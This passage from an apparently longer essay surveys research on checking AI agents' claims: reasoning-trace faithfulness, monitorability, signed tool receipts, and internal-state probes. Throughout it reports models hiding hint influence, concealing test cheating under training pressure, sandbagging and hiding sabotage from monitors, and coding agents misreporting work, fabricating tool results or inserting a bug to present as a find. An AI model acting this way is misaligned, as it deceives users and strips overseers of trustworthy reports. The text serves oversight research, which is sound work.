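Correct citations also don't prove what the assistant says about its own work. If it says that it read all forty papers on a list, it could have cited all forty correctly from abstracts or memory. A user or auditor could test whether it used a particular paper by changing a result in that paper and running the task again. If the assistant reports the changed result, it relied on the paper in that run, whether or not it cited the paper. This test is a form of inspection, so it doesn't depend on what the assistant chooses to disclose.

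## Reasoning traces

An auditor can find out whether an assistant used a paper by changing the paper and rerunning the task. A reasoning trace seems to offer similar knowledge without the experiment, because it contains what the model wrote before answering. If a coding agent's trace includes the note "one test still fails, skip it", the user learns something that the closing summary left out. A trace with no such note is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on whether the trace records how the model produced its answer or is another message from the model, like the summary.

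A reasoning trace is partly a record of the model's work and partly the model's own report of that work. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next one. The trace can therefore hold intermediate results, much as paper does for a person doing long division. But the model also computes a great deal in its internal activations, and nothing forces it to write down everything that influenced it. The same network, shaped by the same training, produces both the trace and claims such as "all done".

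Users often don't see the raw reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the raw trace, the summary a provider may release in its place, and the explanation in the final answer. A summary can drop the model's hesitations and corrections, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The provider also becomes a second sender, because it controls how the summary is made.

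### The hint experiment

The usual test of a trace plants an influence that the experimenter knows about and checks whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
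3. Compare the answers. If the model has switched to the hinted option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. In those cases only, read the trace to see whether the model acknowledges the hint.

Only the hint changed between the two runs, so it is the likely cause of the switch. A model may occasionally switch by chance, and the test then wrongly counts its trace as unfaithful for not acknowledging the hint.

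*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) made this version of the test well known. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

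The results varied with the kind of hint and the method of judging. For the first column of results in the table, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second column comes from a search for telltale keywords, and three other models judged the traces in which the search found none.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three judges |
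|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree because a model can mention an influence in its trace without presenting it as a reason for its answer. Almost every trace mentioned the expert, for example, but the single judge found that only about half presented the expert's opinion that way.

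DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its rate in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. An acknowledgment rate therefore describes a model in a particular test and can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

Models acknowledged hints far more often in their traces than in their final answers. A rough keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks down 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4% of these cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A user who sees only the answer therefore misses most of the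 acknowledgments. Young describes the gap as systematic suppression. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer to such a question normally leaves out the reasons.

Coding agents get much of their information from files and tools, so their traces are less revealing than these results suggest. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. Signs of the user's views appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Among answers that matched those views, the share whose traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer was lower for every model when the signs came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. The share was also lower when the model had to infer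 the user's views from raw emails or browsing history instead of reading a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

### How much a clean trace proves

The likelihood ratio from the discussion of hard evidence turns an acknowledgment rate into a conclusion about a single answer. Suppose that a cue drives 20% of a model's answers, that the model acknowledges the cue in a share *a* of those cases, and that it never reports a cue that had no effect. An acknowledgment then proves that the cue drove the answer. If the trace is clean, meaning that it doesn't acknowledge a cue, the probability that a cue drove the answer anyway is

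0.2(1 − *a*) / (0.2(1 − *a*) + 0.8)

If a reader starts with a 20% suspicion that an answer was influenced, a trace that acknowledges no influence lowers it to about 13% at the lowest acknowledgment rate in Young's study (39.7%) and to about 2.5% at the highest (89.9%). The likelihood ratios in favor of an uninfluenced answer are about 1.7 and 10. If the reader sees only a final answer that acknowledges no influence, the suspicion falls to about 15%, because the acknowledgment rate in final answers is 28.6%.

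The calculation is only an illustration. I made up the 20% figure, the acknowledgment rates come from planted hints, and a real model may sometimes attribute its answer to a cue that had no effect. But it shows that the same clean trace can be fairly good evidence from one model and almost none from another. A user usually can't tell which kind of model wrote it.

It also suggests why unraveling fails here, though this is an inference from the theory. A model that no cue influenced can't easily prove it, just as an agent can't easily prove that its program has no faults. It can only write a trace that mentions no cue, which is also what a model writes when it follows a cue without disclosing it. If readers treated every such trace as a sign of hidden influence, they would be wrong in most of the cases above, and the honest model couldn't correct them.

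### Explanations that predict behavior

Hint experiments are becoming less useful because newer models follow the hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, which doesn't require tricking the model. An explanation should help with this if it accurately describes how the model decides.

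They asked a model, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and why. A second model, the predictor, saw the answer and guessed what the first would conclude about another patient who differed in one or two respects. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

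If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, that is a gain of 10 out of a possible 30 points, so it scores 33%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusions were the same when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. One of the researchers works at Google DeepMind, so this was not an outside evaluation of Gemini.

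Any sensible explanation might provide part of the benefit, whichever model wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The advantage is small, but it suggests that models have some access to their own reasons. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage when models forecast their general tendencies, possibly because explaining a decision just made is easier.

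Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it avoids taking action when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, killing the men again. A reader would have had to run the second case to find anything wrong with the first explanation.

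These results are more encouraging than those of the hint experiments, but they mostly concern decisions based on a short list of facts, where the models had no evident reason to hide anything. They are also averages. Explanations that improve predictions by a third of the possible amount are useful for studying a model, but much less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

### When the work has to be written down

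Traces come closest to hard evidence when a model can't do a task without them. Suppose a problem takes twenty dependent steps and the model can do only three before it has to write something down. If it reaches the right answer, and couldn't have looked it up or guessed it, most of the steps must be in the trace. A model that hadn't done the work could not have produced the answer, so the trace passes the availability test. Likewise, an agent that needs a long calculation to plan sabotage would have to do part of the planning in writing.

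This is the necessity argument, which Emmons and colleagues made in 2025. It could explain the poor results of the hint experiments. The model doesn't need written reasoning to pick the option a professor recommends, so it can settle on its answer first and use the trace to justify it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) dispute the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, reporting that monitors can miss important influences even when the model needs its trace to reach the answer.

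Researchers can test how much a model depends on its trace by cutting the trace short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and, according to Young, found that the effect varied substantially by task. A user relying on the necessity argument therefore needs to know that it holds for the task at hand. A long trace doesn't show that it holds, because a model can write many steps it didn't need.

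*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists necessity as only the first of five conditions for useful monitoring. The trace must also be in readable language and reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behavior, and reading the trace must add something to watching the model's actions.

Fewer tasks require a reasoning trace as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing any reasoning, expressed as a length of time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the difficulty at which the model has a 50% success rate rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if similar problems had appeared in its training data. If the figure is roughly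 right, Astra can do without a trace on many problems where Sol needed one.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behavior they care about. Neither property guarantees the other. An agent might accurately describe a security flaw in terms too technical for the user to assess. That trace would be faithful but hard to monitor. Another agent might give false reasons for everything it does but always use the phrase "make the tests pass" before tampering with a test. Its traces would be unfaithful, but a reader who had noticed the habit could catch the tampering every time.

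Li and colleagues found cases where each of the two properties was present without the other. In the first case, open-weight models looked for security flaws in computer programs. When the researchers altered a pattern in a model's activations associated with identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they altered random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the computation. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, even though it had the correct answers. Always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time.

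In the second case, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of an authority's hint, but seven analyses of the model's activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the traces were faithful. It also didn't show that the traces helped the monitor, because a rule based only on the final answers did equally well.

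A user checking an agent's work mostly needs monitorability, which developers can measure directly by counting how many known cases of misconduct a monitor catches. Faithfulness matters more when nobody knows in advance what to look for, but it is harder to measure because the experimenter rarely knows what produced an answer.

The available measures of faithfulness have not done well when researchers compared them with an independent standard. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic scores with human judgments and concludes that the scores fail to detect unfaithful traces when models give wrong answers, which is probably when users most need them. It also found that the documentation of the benchmark it used swapped the labels for correct and incorrect answers, so anyone who followed it would have reversed the two groups.

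*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models when other evidence had already shown which was more faithful. One measure, based on how much the answer shifts when the trace is removed, ranked the models in the wrong order, although several others ranked them correctly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that existing measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and should not be treated as interchangeable.

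The standards are imperfect too. A person who labels a trace as faithful can't see the computation behind it, and a planted hint reveals only one influence among many. So a score that matches a label poorly isn't always wrong, but the mismatch makes a developer's claim to have "improved faithfulness" hard to interpret unless the developer names the measure and shows that other measures moved the same way.

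### Training pressure on traces

A trace is most informative when the model gains nothing by making it look good. Suppose a developer penalizes a coding agent whenever its trace mentions cheating on a test. The agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and training may reinforce either. Davies and Bearman, citing experiments by Baker and colleagues, warn that such penalties lead models to hide bad intentions instead of changing the behavior.

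This could mislead the developer. Suppose the agent cheats on 20% of tasks both before and after the training, but mentions the cheating in 80% of those cases before and only 20% after.

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent cheats | 20% | 20% |
| Traces that mention cheating | 16% | 4% |
| Chance that the agent cheated, given a clean trace | 4.8% | 16.7% |

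The agent cheats as often as before, but three-quarters of the warnings disappear, which looks like progress to the developer. If the agent stopped mentioning its cheating altogether, a reader who saw a clean trace would still put the chance of cheating at 20%, and the trace would be cheap talk on this point.

Rewarding traces for looking good has the same effect. If graders prefer traces that include "I checked the edge cases", the agent will learn to write that sentence whether or not it checked them. The sentence is then as uninformative as "all done". Traces are therefore most informative when nobody grades them, unlike confessions, which training can directly reward for honesty.

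This puts developers in an awkward position, since the natural response to an alarming trace is to train the model not to produce another. They can still use traces in other ways. If a trace shows that the agent found a loophole in a test, the developer can fix the test and leave the trace out of the reward. But a developer who discards every model version with alarming traces is still selecting for clean ones, which can create some of the same pressure as training.

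Leaving traces ungraded doesn't ensure that they are faithful. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint but, according to Young, mentioned it less than 2% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found signs that explanations from one family of models, Olmo 3, became more faithful during training. The studies used different measures, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

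### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage from the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else, and suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is the necessity argument, which becomes less reassuring as the range of such tasks grows.

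Monitorability also fell in ordinary tests, where the model wasn't asked to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of this drop to shorter traces, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs, and says that Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words. Most of the gap closed when the company compared longer traces of similar length, but it remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these tests, the added information changed Astra's answers, but the reason in its trace appeared unrelated to that information.

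The cause of the drop matters because a developer could stop grading traces but could hardly make a more capable model rely on them more. In remarks quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the drop to "a jump in intelligence" and not to direct training pressure on traces or changes in the model's design. Outsiders can't easily check this without the raw traces and details of the model's design, and Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified third parties access to both. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish only some of the five monitorability indicators they propose, though each indicator has been reported by at least one of the companies.

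Even authorized testers may not receive a reasoning trace. During the AI Security Institute's work with Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries from long simulated cyberattacks were missing. The gap was in OpenAI's service, so a reader who inferred from each missing summary that the model was hiding something would have been wrong.

Monitors that saw Astra's actions and final outputs but not its traces did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement came from flaws in the tests. Monitors that also saw the traces still generally did worse than they had with Sol, so the clearer actions did not make up for the information missing from the traces.

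## Tool logs and execution records

OpenAI's monitors could see what GPT-6 Astra did even when its traces revealed little, because the software around a model can record its actions. A language model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are short structured requests that name a tool and its inputs. For example, a coding agent might request the command that runs its tests. The surrounding software, called the runtime or harness, executes the command and returns the output to the model. The harness, rather than the model, writes any log of what was run, when it ran and what came back.

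Users often see only the model's account of the log. An agent that writes "48 tests passed" may have copied the number from the output or made it up. The sentence is cheap talk, even if the agent formats it to look like test output.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea found mismatches between agents' claims and their tool records when they tested three models on 12 everyday tasks. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe an agent booking a flight. It clicked the Pay button, didn't check the resulting page, and claimed to see a message confirming the payment. The tool record showed the browser still on the payment page. The agent then added two flights to a calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. A log would correctly show that the agent had created the calendar entries, but those entries don't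 prove that the flights were booked.

### How signed receipts work

A runtime can make its log harder to fake by signing each entry. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that does this, NabaOS.

1. The model requests an email search, and the runtime carries it out.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an identification number, the tool's name, the time and the duration. The receipt also contains hashes of the input and the raw output, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change. Finally, it records the number of results and key facts, such as each sender and subject.
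3. The runtime signs the receipt with a code that it computes from the receipt's fields and a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt.
4. The model receives the search results and the receipt's number, and writes its answer. It also labels each claim as, for example, tool output, an inference or a report that nothing was found, and names the receipt that supports it.
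5. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. A claim that nothing was found must match a count of zero. For an inference, such as "Alice seems stressed", the program checks only that the emails behind it exist.
6. The user receives the answer with a trust rating, which ranges from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

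The runtime issues a receipt for every call and keeps the receipts in a ledger. Comparing an agent's answer with the ledger reveals invented calls, which have no receipt, and omitted calls, which have receipts but don't appear in the answer. If a coding agent ran its tests three times and reported only the best run, the ledger would contain two receipts for unreported runs. Not every omission is suspicious, since agents make many calls that don't affect the result.

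The signature formula in Basu's published design leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone able to edit stored receipts could change the count or the facts unnoticed, unless a checker recomputed them from the original output, whose hash the signature covers.

The method also uses the same key to create and check signatures, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. This is adequate for a company that wants to catch its own model's mistakes, but a user who distrusts the company needs a record that the company doesn't control.

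### What the receipts caught

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted scenarios in four languages and inserted an error into 1,200 of them. The table compares the results with those of a classifier that looked for signs of error in the response without using receipts.

| Inserted error | Detected with receipts | Detected by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
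| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% | 60% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% | 68% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% | 72% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

The system also raised false alarms on 4% of the error-free scenarios and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their rates, which is only 87%. Looking up a receipt should expose every invented call, so the system may have missed 5.8% of them because it had trouble matching claims to receipts.

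The inserted errors were simple, such as a changed number or name, and real mistakes may be subtler. The check for inferences also depends partly on the model's own labels, which are cheap talk. A model that labeled every guess as tool output could evade much of that check, though not the checks for invented calls and wrong counts. A receipt is also still valid if the tool returned false data.

### Who keeps the log

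A signature shows that nobody has altered an entry, but it can't show that the log contains every action. In an example from Zhao (2026), *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a company claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent. The agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway, which delivers the messages, recorded four.

Zhao proves that the agent's log alone cannot confirm the company's claim. In one possible history, the agent sent three approved emails and logged them all. In another, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so any rule based only on the log that accepts the claim in the first history also accepts it in the second, where it is false. The user needs a record that would show any unapproved email, from a system that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

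Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. The harness had hash-linked its entries to reveal tampering, but this check flagged none of the 28. A log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

The ledger in Basu's scheme is complete only if every action passes through the runtime. If a coding agent writes a script that contacts ten websites, the runtime may record only one command. Basu acknowledges that the runtime may not control the tool calls of autonomous web agents, and in those cases NabaOS re-fetches the cited pages. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts from the service that receives the agent's request, such as the bank that receives a payment order.

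Stronger proofs of origin also exist. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output without anyone rerunning the model. Hardware attestation uses a key inside a chip to sign a statement of which software a machine is running. Either can make it harder for an operator to lie about what ran, although Basu reports that one recent proof system takes minutes per query. But as Basu points out, a model can run exactly as claimed and still give a false answer. An attested machine can also correctly run a test that has nothing to do with the user's request.

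### How often reports depart from the record

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from developers' conversations with coding agents against the record of the work. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

Of 339 classified claims from cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. That share may not apply to errors that users never notice.

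Many of these reports described real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a website's new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version. A log confirms that these agents did the work, but not that they achieved what they reported.

The 37% figure also covers honest mistakes and small errors, so it is not a rate of deliberate deception. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used a narrower measure. It gave 14 agent configurations coding tasks with a tempting shortcut and checked whether they took the shortcut and then reported success. Most of them did not do this in any of 12 runs.

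Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. A sender that wants a high estimate would produce this pattern, but so would an overconfident one. The sample is small, but users should probably focus their checking on claims of success.

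A checker can miss an unsupported claim even with the log. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it missed about 40% of them. A detector built on the same model, with guidance on the common patterns of unfaithful claims, missed 13%.

### Results that no tool returned

Some agents report a tool's results without having called any tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models, most of them now old, with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Agents did this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

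The harness caused much of the problem. When a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message, the harness accepted the answer without carrying out the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool. One open model made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a different interface. As with the text adventure in Bronder's study, better software would prevent many of these false reports without changing the model's incentives.

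Gurram's results also show why a grader should look at the log. On 306 tasks, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% when a program looked for words from a reference text in each answer. The same runs scored 5.6% when a program checked the tool calls and compared the answers with what the tools should have returned.

Agents also sometimes make things up when a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and deliberately caused failures such as locked databases and incomplete results. Across 2,100 runs with these failures, the share that ended in a confident fabrication ranged from 6% to 26%, depending on the agent. Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong or unsupported value that an agent states as fact as a fabrication, whether or not the agent knew it was wrong.

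The kind of failure mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs in which a tool was set to return only part of the data, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them access. For example, one agent added up half the rows in a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. To isolate the cause, the researchers varied only what the tool returned at the point of failure. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal.

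A monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It combined a stronger model, which watched for signs of trouble after an error, with code that checked whether the values in the answer appeared in the tool output and recalculated some totals. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In most of those runs no error message appeared, so the monitor never acted. The revenue figure also matched the rows the agent had received, so comparing the answer with the log would not have exposed it.

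Telling the agents never to invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but didn't help with partial data, where the agents hadn't noticed the problem. If the runtime recorded how many rows the full table contains, the agent or a checker could see that some were missing.

### What a passing test log proves

Suppose the coding agent attaches a signed log of a test run with the output "50 passed". If the user trusts the runtime, the log proves that a certain command produced that output at a certain time. The user should also check the command, because an agent could run a script that only prints "50 passed", and the runtime would sign that output too.

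Even a genuine test run may not cover the task. In an example from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, an agent reported "All tests passing" and declared the system ready for release, although it hadn't changed the faulty function. The visible tests checked only that the program loaded and handled empty input, while the fault affected other input.

Signing the log also doesn't stop an agent from weakening its tests. In the earlier example, a 10% forgery rate cut a passing log's likelihood ratio from 8 to 4.6. If agents instead edit failing tests until they pass, and do so equally often, the ratio also falls to 4.6, even though every log is genuine.

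A changed test file is a weak warning sign by itself. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents and found that they edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, mostly because the task asked for new tests. A narrower search found no tests that the agents had marked to skip, and no case in which an agent's version of the project passed while the original tests failed. Users can run the second check by keeping a copy of the original tests and running it on the finished program.

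The agent may also change the program after testing it. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A log with a hash of the program at each test would reveal such a change, because none of the hashes would match the delivered file.

### Which claims a log can settle

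The tests of availability, relevance and completeness give different results for different claims, even when the agent can't write to the log.

| Claim | Could the same log accompany a false claim? | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ran and passed | No, if the command ran the real tests | Nothing |
| The program does what the user asked | Yes, if the tests miss a fault or the agent weakened them | Independent tests that cover the request |
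| The assistant read all forty papers | Yes, since it can open a file and ignore the contents | A test of whether changing a paper changes the answer |
| The agent never opened the customer file | Yes, if it could reach the file without going through the recorder | A record of every route to the file |

Logs come closest to the kind of evidence the theory assumes when the claim is that a specific action took place or that a tool returned a specific result. An agent whose tests failed can't produce a genuine entry showing that they passed. If the runtime records every call, an agent whose tests passed always has an entry to show, and a user who knows this can reasonably treat a missing entry as a sign that there was no successful run. Citations and traces rarely support this inference, because an honest system may have none that prove its claim.

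A user whose own software automatically receives the complete log can inspect it and doesn't need to infer anything from a failure to disclose it. Outside readers rarely have the complete log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found released code for 83% of them, but released random seeds or execution traces, which others would need to reproduce a run, for only 38%.

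A developer may have a good reason to withhold a log. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that stored receipts can contain sensitive material from the sources an agent used. This is a disclosure cost like those discussed earlier, so a missing log doesn't necessarily mean bad results.

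## Readouts of a model's internal states

A log can show that a coding agent's tests failed before it reported success, but not whether the agent registered the failure. Researchers try to find out by reading the model's internal activations. Such a readout is strong evidence only if a model that misreports its work seldom produces the same reading as an honest one.

### Linear probes

A linear probe turns activations into a single score. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold:

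*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

If the weights are 2 and −1, for example, activations of 0.9 and 0.3 give a score of 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.5, which is above a threshold of 1 and would be flagged. Researchers find the weights by running a model on text they have labeled honest or dishonest and fitting the values that best separate the two groups.

A high probe score shows that the activations resemble those from the dishonest examples, but the resemblance may come from the topic or the style. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to recognize bad answers from the model Qwen3-14B. The probes were 88.2% accurate on topics they had trained on and 81.0% accurate on new ones.

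*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents that use tools, tested a probe for falsified claims. The probe gave a randomly chosen falsified run a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one about 98% of the time, but it was much weaker when false alarms had to be rare. It detected 56.8% of falsified runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

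The agent in that test was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed Gemini's transcripts afterward. The probe therefore measured how GLM represented Gemini's text, and it could not detect information that was in Gemini's internal states but not in the transcripts.

### Descriptions in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs to work as follows:

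1. Run the target model on a prompt and save its activations.
2. Write a question for the oracle, with placeholder symbols in front of it.
3. As the oracle processes each placeholder, add a saved activation vector *v* to the oracle's own vector *h*, scaled to the same length: *h* + ‖*h*‖*v*/‖*v*‖.
4. Read the oracle's answer, which is ordinary text.

They tried this on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the models' internals. It often guessed wrong, and because nobody had trained it to express uncertainty, it tended to answer even when its confidence was low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds problems in the standard training recipe, and its proposed changes include giving the oracle activations from several layers (the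 successive stages of a model's computation).

A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether an agent knew that its test had failed might answer yes because that sounds plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem because it doesn't ask about any particular property. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes an activation vector in a few short passages. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that researchers can't check a description's accuracy directly because nobody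 knows what an activation encodes. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which gave a false impression about the tool. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this. References to deception appeared only as the model wrote the number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

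The Jacobian lens turns a model's activations into words without using a second language model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) estimate how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the same position or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation vector by its layer's matrix, then applying the model's usual step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to say.

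In one session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote about adding the bug, before the model's text contained any word suggesting deception. However, "fake" also appeared when Opus 4.5 read search results that a tester had fabricated, so the word alone doesn't show whether a model is deceiving someone or has noticed that someone is deceiving it.

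### Confabulated descriptions

The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add plausible details that the activations don't contain. One autoencoder wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur across neighboring words.

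*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose a description of the coding agent reads "the model has just seen a failed test and plans to hide it". The mention of a failed test might be enough to recover the activation, and the claim about hiding it could then be false with little or no effect on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text, not about what the model intended.

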